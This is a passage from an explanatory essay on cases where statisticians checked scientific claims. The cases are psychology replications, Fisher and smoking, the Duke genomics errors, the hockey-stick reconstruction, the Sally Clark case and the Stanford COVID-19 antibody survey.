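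Daniel Gilbert, Gary King and colleagues objected in 2016 that these results were consistent with psychology being highly reproducible. Some replications differed greatly from the originals. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon. By Gilbert's count, replications succeeded about 60 per cent of the time when the original researchers had endorsed the plan beforehand, and 15 per cent when they had not. He and his colleagues also argued that chance alone would make some replications of true findings fail.

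Nosek's group replied that the objection relied on statistical misconceptions and a selective reading of correlations. For example, researchers who were unsure of their original finding may have been less willing to endorse a replication plan, so the changes in procedure need not have caused the failures. The group thought the data could be read optimistically or pessimistically but did not yet justify either reading.

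Charles Ebersole and colleagues later separated these explanations better in *Many Labs 5* (2020). They took 10 of the replications that had worried the original researchers, revised the procedures with expert reviewers, and ran both the old and the revised versions in several laboratories. The median correlation was .05 with the revised procedures and .04 with the old ones, compared with .37 in the original studies. Poor copying therefore explains little of why these replications failed, even though they were the cases most favourable to Gilbert's argument.

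### Hidden moderators

A *moderator* is anything that changes the size of an effect, such as the participants' culture or the period in which they live. If an effect depends on a moderator that nobody has noticed, a careful replication can fail even though the original finding was true of the people studied. A statistician cannot dismiss this objection to a failed replication on general grounds, because whether it holds depends on facts about human behaviour.

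Jay Van Bavel and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual sensitivity in scientific reproducibility*, tried to test whether sensitivity to context was linked to replication failure. Raters who did not know the replication results judged how much the topic of each of the 100 studies was likely to vary with time, culture or location. Studies of more sensitive topics replicated less often, with a correlation of about −.23. The psychologist Yoel Inbar then pointed out that social psychology had both the more sensitive topics and the lower replication rate. When he compared studies within the same branch of psychology, the association largely disappeared. Social psychology's lower rate could reflect sensitivity to context or weaker research, and it is not possible to tell which from these ratings.

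Richard Klein and colleagues (2018) varied the setting directly in *Many Labs 2*, repeating 28 findings in 125 samples with more than 15,000 people from 36 countries and territories. If hidden moderators caused most failures, effects that failed overall should have appeared in some places and not in others. Fifteen of the 28 findings replicated, but those that failed mostly failed everywhere. Eleven effects varied more between samples than chance would explain, but most of these were among the strongest, and only one had an average near zero. Taking part online rather than in a laboratory also made little difference.

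This is strong evidence against moderators that differ between present-day countries and laboratories. It cannot rule out a change that happened everywhere after the original study, such as the spread of social media. But a psychologist who defends a finding this way has to name the change and test it, since an unnamed moderator could excuse any failed replication.

### The dispute over tone

In September 2016 a draft column by Susan Fiske, a social psychologist at Princeton and a former president of the Association for Psychological Science, circulated online. Fiske complained that "self-appointed data police" were attacking researchers and their careers on blogs and social media, where no editor checked the criticism. She called the worst of this "methodological terrorism". She accepted that science needs criticism but wanted it to go through editors and reviewers.

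Gelman, who teaches statistics and political science at Columbia University, answered on his blog with a history of the crisis that went back to Meehl's work in the 1960s. He argued that the usual channels had failed because journals had published the flawed papers and often made it hard to correct them. He thought blogs at least let anyone reply. The published version of Fiske's column dropped the phrase about terrorism but kept its objection to public shaming.

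The positivity-ratio case partly supports both sides. *American Psychologist* nearly kept a sound criticism out of print. But Sokal called the original paper "loony" in his lecture, and the three critics joked in their article about modelling a research team on the physics of smoke and mirrors. The mathematics would have been just as convincing without the jokes. Fredrickson herself called their article "lively" and credited them with raising important questions.

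Many of the leading critics were psychologists, although Fiske's image of self-appointed police suggests outsiders. Meehl and Nosek were plainly psychologists, and Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn worked in business schools but ran psychological experiments. Friedman was an insider, and Brown was a beginner in the field. Sokal was almost a complete stranger to it, and Gelman was an outsider who had read widely in the literature. The defenders also included an outsider, Gilbert's co-author Gary King, a political scientist known for his work on statistical methods.

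### The reformers' own mistakes

Reformers also made claims about method that they had not proved. In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021), Berna Devezer, a marketing researcher, examined several of the movement's slogans with two mathematical psychologists and a statistician. One was that a researcher can never validly test a hypothesis on the data that suggested it. Devezer and colleagues showed mathematically that such a test can be valid if the calculation accounts for how the data led to the hypothesis. They also showed that a claim can have a high replication rate and still be false, just as a scale that reads a kilogram too heavy gives the same wrong weight every time.

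In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues, including Nosek and Leif Nelson, reported that four laboratories had replicated 86 per cent of their new findings by using large samples, full disclosure and *preregistration*, which means recording the planned analysis before seeing the data. The article said that the analyses behind this result were preregistered, but the team had preregistered analyses for individual studies and not for the overall comparison. Devezer and Joseph Bak-Coleman raised the problem, and *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the article in September 2024. The editors also objected that the team had chosen outcomes with knowledge of the data. Protzko and his colleagues admitted the misstatement about preregistration but disputed other criticisms. The retraction removed the best-known evidence that the reforms together produce replicable findings, though it doesn't show that preregistration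 fails.

### The largest replication project

The most extensive results so far come from SCORE, a programme funded by the US Defense Department's research agency. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's attempts to repeat findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The researchers obtained a significant result in the original direction for 49.3 per cent of the papers, counting partial successes where they tested several claims from one paper. The median correlation fell from .25 in the original studies to .10 in the repeats.

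For psychology the rate was 49 per cent across 58 papers, slightly above the 42.5 per cent for economics, but with samples this small the difference could easily be chance. The rise from 36 per cent in 2015 does not mean that psychology improved, because the two projects drew on different journals and years, and SCORE found no significant trend by year of publication across all its fields. SCORE's teams also chose studies partly for how feasible they were to repeat, so the papers they finished are not a random sample.

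The replication rate also depends on how success is defined. Across 13 measures, Tyner and colleagues found success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. The highest came from pooling each replication with the original study, which counts the original evidence towards its own confirmation. They also accept that an unrecognized moderator may explain any single failure. Even a successful replication can repeat the first study's confounders or faulty measures and reach the same wrong interpretation.

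## When have statisticians been right and wrong about medicine, climate and law?

Psychology's critics mostly argued about which findings to believe. In medicine, climate science and law, statisticians have also intervened where doctors, governments and courts had to act on the evidence, and their record is mixed. Ronald Fisher, a principal founder of modern statistics, made the best-known mistake.

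### Smoking and Fisher's gene

By 1957 several large studies had found far more lung cancer among smokers than among non-smokers. That year a group with members from the American Cancer Society and the US National Cancer Institute concluded that smoking was, beyond a reasonable doubt, a cause of the disease, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. After the *British Medical Journal* called for publicity about the danger, Fisher objected in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957) that researchers had not excluded two other explanations: the early stages of cancer might make people want to smoke, or genes might influence both smoking and cancer without either causing the other.

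Fisher was a geneticist as well as a statistician, though not a cancer researcher. He obtained records of twins to find out whether genes influence smoking. Identical twins have the same genes and fraternal twins share about half of theirs, so a genetic influence should make identical twins more alike in their smoking than fraternal twins. *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (Fisher, 1958) reported on male twins in Germany. *Cancer and Smoking* (Fisher, 1958) added female twins from a London psychiatrist's records, some of whom had grown up apart.

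| Twins | Pairs | Pairs with different smoking habits |
|---|---|---|
| German men, identical | 51 | 12 (24%) |
| German men, fraternal | 31 | 16 (52%) |
| London records, identical, separated at or near birth | 27 | 4 (15%) |
| London records, identical, raised together | 26 | 5 (19%) |
| London records, fraternal | 18 | 9 (50%) |

A writer in *New Scientist* had suggested that identical twins influence each other's habits. That was unlikely to explain their similarity, because the separated pairs were as alike as the pairs raised together. But the twin records didn't show whether the genes that affect smoking also affect lung cancer, or by how much.

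In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five co-authors, several of them leading cancer epidemiologists, worked out how strong such a gene would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. If a share s of smokers and a smaller share n of non-smokers carry the gene, then

smokers' risk / non-smokers' risk = [1 + s(k − 1)] / [1 + n(k − 1)]

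As k grows, this ratio approaches s/n but never exceeds it. The gene could therefore explain a ninefold risk only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 10 per cent of non-smokers carried it, at least 90 per cent of smokers would have to. A hypothetical gene that raised the risk tenfold and was present in 60 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers would make the smokers' risk only 6.4/2.8, or about 2.3, times as high. In *Smoking and lung cancer*, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues concluded that the excess was too great for an indirect association to explain. They added, in a passage quoted in *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021), that nobody had found or suggested an agent of the necessary strength.

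Later data supported them. One of the co-authors, E. Cuyler Hammond, matched 36,975 heavy smokers with non-smokers of similar age, drinking habits, health and many other traits. In 122 of these pairs, exactly one man died of lung cancer. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) reports that he was the smoker in 110 pairs and the non-smoker in 12, a ratio of about 9.2. Zhang and Small (2026) calculate in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* that even at the lower end of the confidence interval, a gene would have to be five times as common among smokers to explain the result.

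Researchers eventually found a gene of the kind Fisher had proposed. Variants on chromosome 15 affect both smoking and, separately, lung cancer. But Zhang and Small report that two copies multiply the odds of lung cancer by only 1.7 at a given level of smoking. Even if every smoker had two copies and every non-smoker had none, the variants alone could not make smokers' odds of lung cancer much more than 1.7 times those of non-smokers.

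On cigarettes, Fisher was right that an association alone can't rule out a common cause. But he was wrong to treat that possibility as a reason to withhold judgement without calculating how strong the common cause would have to be. Nineteen studies agreed with one another, and Fisher (1958) dismissed them as "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind", which would have been fair if a modest bias could have produced all their results. He also warned that the case against cigarettes could prove to be a "catastrophic and complacent howler" that would discredit statistics.

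Fisher also made a factual mistake about the disease. He conceded that genes could not explain the rapid rise in lung cancer, but he argued that smoking could not explain it either. Smoking had increased greatly among women and little among men over the previous fifty years, yet lung cancer had risen faster in men. This argument did not account for the long delay between starting to smoke and developing cancer. In *The Biology of Cancer*, a review of a book by the sceptic P. R. J. Burch, Peto (1976) gave the conventional estimate that incidence rises as the fourth or fifth power of the years since a person started smoking, so doubling the years multiplies the risk by 16 to 32. Cigarettes had become common among men around the First World War and among women some 30 years later, so few women in 1957 had smoked for long enough to have a high risk.

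According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, trends over time mattered more in the actual debate than Cornfield's arithmetic. A direct test did not appear until 1996, when a study of identical twins of whom only one smoked found more lung cancer in the smokers. Burch was not persuaded by the trends. In *The Biology of Cancer*, Burch (1977) responded to the review by arguing that recorded death rates had risen at about the same time in both sexes, although women had taken up smoking decades later.

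Cornfield's argument also required knowledge of the subject, because arithmetic can show how strong a confounder must be but not whether one that strong exists. Zhang and Small illustrate this with Linus Pauling's claims about vitamin C. In 1976 he and Ewan Cameron compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took the vitamin with 1,000 similar patients who did not. The treated patients lived about 160 days longer on average, and any hidden difference would have had to account for at least 100 of those days. A difference that large was possible because the matching had left out the stage of the disease. William DeWys of the National Cancer Institute found evidence that doctors had declared the treated patients terminal much earlier in their illness. Randomized trials later found no benefit.

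### Shifted rows and reversed labels

A statistician may need less knowledge of a disease to find a clerical error. In late 2006 Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke University announced a way to choose chemotherapy for individual patients. They took laboratory cancer cells that were especially sensitive or resistant to a drug, found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and used those genes to predict how a patient's tumour would respond. Doctors at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method, so Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, two of the centre's specialists in analysing such data, tried to reproduce it.

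Baggerly and Coombes, who were already familiar with cancer research, found in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009) that the most common errors were simple ones. The Duke team had tested its predictions for the drug doxorubicin on 122 leukaemia patients, listing 23 as sensitive to the drug and 99 as resistant. The study that supplied the data listed 94 as sensitive and 28 as resistant. The near-reversal suggested that someone had swapped the labels, in which case the test would recommend doxorubicin to patients who were unlikely to benefit from it.

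Potti and his colleague Joseph Nevins replied in 2007 that the labels were accurate and the method "reproducible and robust". But only 84 of the 122 samples in the file they posted were distinct. One appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times. After a published correction in 2008, a replacement list had 95 entries but only 80 distinct samples, six of which were labelled both sensitive and resistant.

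The gene lists had a different fault. For cisplatin, a lung cancer drug, most of the published gene names were one row away from the data that had produced the result. When Baggerly and Coombes allowed for the shift, they could recreate the published diagram exactly and account for 41 of the 45 entries in the gene list. The remaining four included the DNA-repair genes ERCC1 and ERCC4, which had made the result more convincing because they seemed to fit the biology, and which the researchers had cited as a reason to trust the prediction. Two of the four were not on the type of chip used to measure the cells.

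Anyone who could compare two columns could confirm the duplicates and the shifted rows, but other objections required pharmacology. Cyclophosphamide, for example, has no direct effect on cells in a dish because the body must first convert it into its active form, so the Duke method had no obvious way to find cells sensitive to it. Baggerly and Coombes found that the cells listed for cyclophosphamide were the same ones the Duke group had used for another drug, pemetrexed. Those cells differed in their sensitivity to pemetrexed but not to cyclophosphamide. Baggerly and Coombes's attempt to reproduce the best published predictions for cyclophosphamide did worse than chance.

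They published their first objections in 2007, but clinical trials were still using the predictions to assign patients to treatments in 2009. Duke suspended the trials that October, restarted them early in 2010 after an internal review, and closed them later that year. *Nature Medicine* retracted the original paper in January 2011, more than three years after the first published criticism. The difficulty of the objections does not easily explain the delay. Poor documentation had hidden the errors so well that they survived two published corrections, and the critics had to reconstruct what the Duke team had done before they could show what was wrong.

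### The hockey stick

In 1998 and 1999 the climate scientists Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes estimated temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere over the past 1,000 years. Thermometer records do not go back that far, so they used *proxies*, natural records of past climate such as tree rings, ice cores and corals. Their curve fell slowly until about 1850 and then rose steeply, like a hockey stick. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change featured it in a 2001 report. Its main critics came from outside climate science. Stephen McIntyre had worked in the mining industry, and Ross McKitrick was an economist.

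One of their objections concerned *principal component analysis*, a method for condensing many data series into a few patterns, the first of which captures the most variation. Analysts normally first subtract each series' average over the whole period, but Mann's team subtracted the average for 1902–1995, which gives extra weight to any series whose recent values differ from its earlier ones.

Two invented 600-year series show why. Series A is 0 for the first five centuries and 1 in the sixth. Series B alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 throughout.

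| Average subtracted | Mean squared deviation, series A | Mean squared deviation, series B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 600 years | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Last century only | 0.83 | 0.25 |

B varies more than A with the usual centring, but with the other centring A appears to vary more than three times as much as B, so the method will favour A's hockey-stick shape. Someone can check this without knowing whether the numbers came from trees or share prices.

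Two reports examined the criticism in 2006. For one of them, a committee of the US House of Representatives sought advice from the statistician Edward Wegman, who formed an unpaid panel with two colleagues, Scott and Said. Their *Ad Hoc Committee Report on the 'Hockey Stick' Global Climate Reconstruction* obtained results similar to McIntyre and McKitrick's and called their criticisms "valid and compelling". The panel thought that someone without statistical training could easily have missed the error, and found no evidence that Mann's team had worked closely with mainstream statisticians. They thought Mann's analysis could not support the claim that the 1990s were the hottest decade of the millennium. But they noted that McIntyre and McKitrick had pointed out problems without trying to reconstruct past temperatures themselves, which left open what a sound analysis would find.

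The National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006) agreed that the centring tends to bias the shape of the curve and did not recommend the method. However, other researchers had obtained broadly similar curves without principal components, so the report concluded that the method had not unduly influenced the estimates of average temperature.

The Council took a different objection more seriously. The part of the 1999 curve before the sixteenth century depended heavily on data from the Great Basin in the western United States, and McIntyre and McKitrick had questioned the use of bristlecone pines in particular. Determining whether a pine's growth follows temperature, rainfall or something else requires knowledge of tree physiology and of the places where the trees grow, which statistical theory can't supply.

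The Council also found that published reconstructions had understated their uncertainty. It had high confidence in the warming of the twentieth century, but called it only "plausible" that recent decades were the warmest of the past thousand years. It had even less confidence in Mann's claims about the 1990s and the year 1998, and on those its view was close to Wegman's. The Council did not think this seriously weakened the case for human-caused warming. Temperature reconstructions are not the primary evidence for that case, according to the National Academies' *High confidence that planet is warmest in 400 years* (2006).

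Agreement among reconstructions is weaker evidence if they share data or authors. Wegman and colleagues raised this problem after counting at least 43 researchers who had published with Mann, and the Council accepted that some reconstructions used the same records. But one of the reconstructions it cited used no tree-ring networks for changes over a century or longer. Mann, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Proxy-based reconstructions of hemispheric and global surface temperature variations*, followed the Council's suggestions and used many more proxies. They found that recent warmth was unusual for at least the past 1,300 years, whether or not they included tree rings. The original team was checking its own work, though with new data and methods. McIntyre and McKitrick were right about the centring, but the later work gives little reason to think correct centring would have removed the recent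 warming from the curve.

### Two cot deaths in one family

Roy Meadow, the paediatrician who testified for the prosecution at Sally Clark's trial, started from a frequency of 1 in 8,543 for cot death in a family like the Clarks, who were affluent and did not smoke. He squared it:

8,543 × 8,543 = 72,982,849, or about 73 million

Meadow knew far more about infant deaths than most statisticians, but the probability rule he used was outside his expertise. The Royal Statistical Society needed no medical knowledge to object that he had not shown the deaths to be independent. Squaring the chance of one death would still have been correct if the deaths were in fact independent. The Society's further claim, that the true chance was probably much higher, therefore relied on the fact that siblings share genes and a home.

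Meadow also told the court that, with about 700,000 births a year in Britain, two such deaths would happen by chance once every hundred years. The division is roughly right (73 million divided by 700,000 is 104), but the Royal Statistical Society pointed out that the 1 in 73 million figure was for families like the Clarks, while the 700,000 births were to families of every kind.

Some newspapers made a further mistake by reporting 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental. Lawyers call this the *prosecutor's fallacy*. Two cot deaths in one family are rare, but so are two murders, and a jury has to compare the two probabilities. The mathematician Ray Hill estimated that two baby deaths in a randomly chosen family are about ten times as likely to be cot deaths as murders, according to CAUSEweb's *I was quoting the statistics, I wasn't pretending to be a statistician*. That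 would make the probability of cot death 10/11, or about 91 per cent, before considering any medical evidence.

Hill's figure was a rival estimate, so it depended much more on facts about families than the objection to squaring did. If the chance of a second cot death were a tenth of what he assumed, cot death and murder would be equally likely explanations. An error in the murder rate would also change the answer. The philosopher Neven Sesardic later argued that the public advice from the Society and several prominent academics had problems at every step of its reasoning. A critic can dispute their estimates and still reject Meadow's squaring.

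Statisticians had little influence on Clark's first appeal, in October 2000. Philip Dawid, a professor of statistics and one of the defence's experts, explained in *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid* that he had researched the use of probability in legal evidence and testified in several cases. The judges thought it unnecessary to hear the statistical experts in person and relied on written submissions. They recognized flaws in the calculation but accepted that it established "a very broad point", the rarity of two cot deaths in a family, and they upheld the conviction. The rarity of two cot deaths was of little use without a comparison with the rarity of two murders.

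In January 2002 the Society asked the Lord Chancellor to ensure that only qualified statisticians present statistical evidence in court. According to Solicitors Journal's *Learning from the Sally Clark case*, a review commission sent Clark's case back to the court that July because of the new bacterial evidence, not the statistics.

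## What went wrong with the early COVID-19 antibody surveys?

In April 2020 a team led from Stanford University estimated that infections with COVID-19 in one Californian county were 50 to 85 times as numerous as confirmed cases. If this was right, the disease was far less deadly than most governments feared. The team included John Ioannidis, who was famous for explaining how false positives mislead researchers, but within days statisticians objected that false positives might explain most or all of the result.

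### Ioannidis before the survey

Ioannidis is a physician and epidemiologist. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), he treated a significance test much as a doctor might treat a blood test. Suppose that researchers in a field test R true hypotheses for every false one. The *power* of their studies is the chance of detecting an effect that exists, and α is the significance threshold, usually 5 per cent. Then

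share of significant findings that are true = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

If one hypothesis is true for every ten that are false, and studies have 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent significance threshold, about 62 per cent of significant findings are true (0.08/0.13). With 20 per cent power, the share falls to 29 per cent, and biased analysis or reporting lowers it further. When few hypotheses are true, false positives can outnumber true ones, as they can in a blood test for a rare disease.

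In March 2020 Ioannidis argued in STAT, a health news site, that governments were making drastic decisions without reliable data. He dismissed the worldwide fatality rate of 3.4 per cent, calculated by dividing reported deaths by reported cases, because nobody knew how many mild infections had gone uncounted. He found better evidence on the cruise ship Diamond Princess, where seven of about 700 infected people had died. After adjusting for the passengers' ages, he considered any fatality rate from 0.05 to 1 per cent reasonable for Americans.

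According to *The Ioannidis Affair* (2020), a Scientific American opinion piece defending him, Ioannidis wrote that American deaths could be as low as 10,000 or could approach levels not seen since the 1918 flu pandemic. The low figure combined a fatality rate of 0.3 per cent with the assumption that only 1 per cent of Americans would catch the virus. The United States passed 10,000 deaths within three weeks. No rule of method could justify the 1 per cent assumption, because how far a virus spreads depends on the virus and the people it infects. But the essay's main request, that researchers test a random sample of the population and repeat the test at regular intervals, was sensible.

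### Fifty positive tests

The Stanford team soon collected data of this kind, though not from a random sample. *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2020) reported on 3,330 residents of a county of about 1.9 million people. The team recruited volunteers through Facebook advertisements, and they drove to one of three sites on 3 or 4 April to give a small blood sample. Each adult could bring one child. The team used a rapid test for antibodies, which the immune system makes against a virus and which usually remain after the infection ends. Fifty people, or 1.5 per cent, tested positive.

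The volunteers were not representative of the county's population. Women made up 63 per cent of the volunteers. Hispanic people made up only 8 per cent, but were 26 per cent of the county's population. The team therefore gave more weight to volunteers from under-represented combinations of postcode, sex and ethnicity. Positive results were more common in those groups, so weighting raised the positive rate from 1.5 to 2.81 per cent. The team then corrected for test errors under three sets of assumptions about the test's accuracy. The resulting estimates ranged from 2.49 to 4.16 per cent, or 48,000 to 81,000 infections in a county with 956 confirmed cases.

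The team also estimated the *infection fatality rate*, the share of infected people who die. The county had recorded 50 deaths by 10 April. To allow for the delay between infection and death, the team assumed deaths would keep growing by 6 per cent a day and projected about 100 by 22 April. Dividing 100 deaths by the estimates of 81,000 and 48,000 infections gives fatality rates of 0.12 and 0.2 per cent.

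The authors Eran Bendavid, Jay Bhattacharya and Ioannidis all belonged to Stanford's department of medicine, and Ioannidis also belonged to its department of epidemiology. Bhattacharya had trained in both medicine and economics. In Collins and Evans's terms, the team had at least interactional expertise in epidemiology, and some members had contributory expertise.

### Correcting for errors in the test

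Besides its specificity, an antibody test has a *sensitivity*, the share of people with antibodies whom it correctly reports as positive. Positive results come partly from these people and partly from people without antibodies who test positive by mistake:

observed rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Prevalence here means the true share of people with antibodies. Solving for it gives

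prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table applies this formula to the unweighted rate of 1.5 per cent, with a sensitivity of 80 per cent.

| Specificity | False positives expected if none of the 3,330 had antibodies | Estimated prevalence | Infections per confirmed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.9% | 38 |
| 99.5% | 17 | 1.3% | 26 |
| 99% | 33 | 0.6% | 13 |
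| 98.5% | 50 | 0% | 0 |

If specificity falls from 100 per cent to 98.5 per cent, the estimated prevalence falls from 1.9 per cent to zero. Below 98.5 per cent, the formula gives a negative prevalence, which is impossible.

There was little evidence on the test's specificity. The manufacturer had tried the test on 371 blood samples from before the pandemic and found two false positives. The Stanford team tried it on another 30 and found none. The combined specificity was 99.5 per cent (399 of 401), with a 95 per cent confidence interval, by the team's own calculation, of 98.3 to 99.9 per cent. At the low end of that range, all 50 positives in the survey could have been false. The team's highest estimate of prevalence, 4.16 per cent, used only the 30 local samples to measure specificity and so assumed it was 100 per cent.

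The preprint's final intervals did not reflect this doubt. Before the correction for test errors, the interval around the weighted rate ran from 1.45 to 4.16 per cent, allowing for participants who came from the same household. After correction with the manufacturer's data, it ran from 1.80 to 3.17 per cent, about half as wide. Uncertainty about the test should have made it wider, and a reader could notice this problem without knowing anything about antibodies. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford study finds COVID-19 cases were undercounted 50- to 85-fold* (2020), Jeffrey Spence, a genetics researcher at Stanford, traced the problem to an extra step in which the team appeared to have divided the variance by the number of participants.

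*Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic*, an article in the statistics magazine CHANCE, agrees that the intervals were wrong but concedes that handling all the uncertainties and adjustments at once was not easy with classical methods.

### Reanalyses by outsiders

Other researchers reanalysed the published counts with *Bayesian* models. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each possible value is before the data come in, and uses the data to revise it. Such a model can estimate prevalence, sensitivity and specificity together, so that the prevalence estimate reflects uncertainty about the test's accuracy.

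Stephen Bennett and Mark Steyvers, cognitive scientists at the University of California, Irvine, published one of the first reanalyses of the Stanford survey. In *Estimating COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2020), they concluded that between 0.27 and 3.21 per cent of the county had probably been infected. That range runs from the bottom of their interval without demographic weights (0.27 to 1.72 per cent) to the top of their interval with them (0.49 to 3.21 per cent). Even with the weights, they calculated a 79 per cent chance that the true rate was below the Stanford team's lowest estimate.

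Bennett and Steyvers seem to have made their own mistake by counting the manufacturer's results for two types of antibody as 160 separate patient samples, although the preprint mentions only 85. This made the test look more sensitive than it was. It had little effect on their conclusion, which depended mainly on specificity. It is an easy mistake for someone who does not work with laboratory tests.

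Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, began with a similar model and obtained 0 to 1.8 per cent, without demographic weights. They then dropped the assumption that the test was equally accurate everywhere. By late April the Stanford team had gathered 13 sets of results on samples presumed to be negative. Gelman and Vehtari (2022), in *Building up to a hierarchical model*, list one set with 1,102 correct results out of 1,102 and another with 29 out of 31. Such different results are unlikely if the test's specificity was the same in every set. Gelman and Carpenter therefore used a *hierarchical model*, which assumes that the specificities are similar but can differ, and uses their spread to estimate how far the specificity in Santa Clara might be from the average.

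With a weak prior, Gelman and Carpenter's model allowed a prevalence as high as 16 per cent, although only 1.5 per cent of the volunteers had tested positive. This was because only three studies had measured the test's sensitivity, too few to rule out that it missed most infections. Gelman and Carpenter thought such a test unrealistic, so they chose a stronger prior, which made large differences in accuracy between studies less plausible, and obtained a range of 0.1 to 2.1 per cent. Their estimate therefore relied on a judgement about how much antibody tests vary. They wrote that finding the true prevalence would take more data, assumptions and knowledge of the subject.

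The Stanford team released a revision ten days after posting its first version, with more data on the test and a new method of calculating the intervals. *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2021), the version published in an epidemiology journal, added age to the weights. The table gives 95 per cent intervals for each analysis, with those for the revision taken from a summary in *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*.

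| Analysis | Without demographic weights | With demographic weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford team, first version (lowest to highest limit) | not given after test correction | 1.8–5.7% |
| Bennett and Steyvers | 0.27–1.72% | 0.49–3.21% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, simple model | 0–1.8% | not attempted |
| Gelman and Carpenter, hierarchical model | 0.1–2.1% | not attempted |
| Stanford team, revision | 0.7–1.8% | 1.3–4.7% |
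| Stanford team, published version | 0.7–1.8% | 1.3–4.2% |

The team's central estimate stayed at 2.8 per cent with weights but was only 1.2 per cent without them, so the weights mattered at least as much as the disputed specificity. Gelman and Carpenter considered the weights unreliable. Dividing people by 58 postcodes, two sexes and four ethnic categories creates 464 groups, but the team had only 50 positive tests, so a few people with large weights could change the result considerably. Gelman and Carpenter proposed a more stable method of adjustment but could not apply it because they did not have the individual records.

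The published version drew a weaker conclusion than the preprint. It still estimated 53,000 infections, compared with about 1,200 confirmed cases, but concluded only that the disease was "likely more widespread" than the case count indicated.

### Who was correcting whom?

Specialists in medicine had made the estimate, but the sharpest critics of its arithmetic came from outside epidemiology and had never run an antibody survey. Gelman was the statistician who had defended psychology's critics, and Bob Carpenter worked at a centre for computational mathematics. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, showed that the test results did not fit a constant specificity, and found that the data could not exclude a prevalence of zero once specificity could vary.

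Still, public-health researchers raised the same objection. Johns Hopkins' review, *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, judged that the data did not support such dramatic undercounting, and that a modest change in specificity would substantially alter the conclusions. The reviewers also knew that other tests of the same general type had specificities from 93 to 100 per cent. That range, which could not be derived from the formula, made a specificity of 98.5 per cent look quite ordinary.

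### Volunteers with a reason to be tested

Even a perfect test would not have made the volunteers representative. Suppose, in an invented example, that 1 per cent of a county has had the virus and that these people are three times as likely as others to volunteer. The share of infected people among the volunteers would then be

(3 × 0.01) / (3 × 0.01 + 0.99) = 2.9 per cent

Recruiting more volunteers in the same way would narrow the interval around the estimate but would not remove any bias from self-selection. That bias was a serious risk in early April 2020, when people with mild symptoms often could not get a test for the virus itself and the survey offered them a way to find out whether they had been infected. Weighting by postcode, sex and ethnicity corrects for this only if infected people were no more likely to volunteer than uninfected people with the same postcode, sex and ethnicity.

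Recruitment could also have biased the estimate downward. The Stanford Daily repeated a BuzzFeed report that Bhattacharya's wife had advertised the study to a mailing list of parents at a local high school. Bhattacharya answered that the researchers had not authorized the email, and that it seemed to have attracted people from the wealthier and healthier parts of the county. The team slowed recruitment there once it noticed. Healthy people with time to drive to a test site may well have had fewer infections than workers who could not stay at home.

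In its revision, the team tried to estimate the effect of self-selection. It calculated that if people with a cough and fever were three times as common among the volunteers as in the county, this would have added only two to four positive tests. But people may also suspect an infection because, for example, a colleague is sick, and the registration form did not ask about contact with infected people. The team also had no test results from people who saw the advertisement but stayed at home. Any statistician could raise the problem of volunteers, but to judge its size, or even its direction, they needed to know who wanted an antibody test that week.

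Other blood samples from the area suggest a lower prevalence. According to *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood*, one of 1,000 blood donors in the San Francisco Bay Area (0.1 per cent) had antibodies in early April, as did one of 387 hospital patients admitted for non-respiratory complaints (0.26 per cent). If the prevalence among the donors had been 2.8 per cent, about 28 of them would have had antibodies. However, blood donors have to be well, and the Bay Area is much larger than Santa Clara County, so these figures cannot settle the county's prevalence.

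### How deadly was the infection?

Any error in the number of infections carries over into the fatality rate. With the team's own unweighted estimate of 23,000 infections, 100 deaths would mean a rate of about 0.4 per cent, twice the highest figure in the preprint. Estimates from places with large outbreaks had been between 0.5 and 1 per cent, according to Gelman and Carpenter. Gelman also calculated that if the Santa Clara results applied to New York City, 5.4 million people there could be expected to have antibodies. A survey that April suggested about one in five, or 1.7 million.

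Later estimates of the average infection fatality rate differed. The Australian epidemiologists Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz and Lea Merone pooled 24 estimates in 2020 and obtained 0.68 per cent, though they warned that the estimates varied greatly. Ioannidis's 2021 review in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* covered antibody surveys from 51 places and found a median of 0.23 per cent, or 0.05 per cent for people under 70. In a 2023 review with colleagues, he put the median for people under 70 at about 0.095 per cent. The reviewers accepted different surveys and combined them in different ways, and a median across places is not the same as an infected person's average risk of death.

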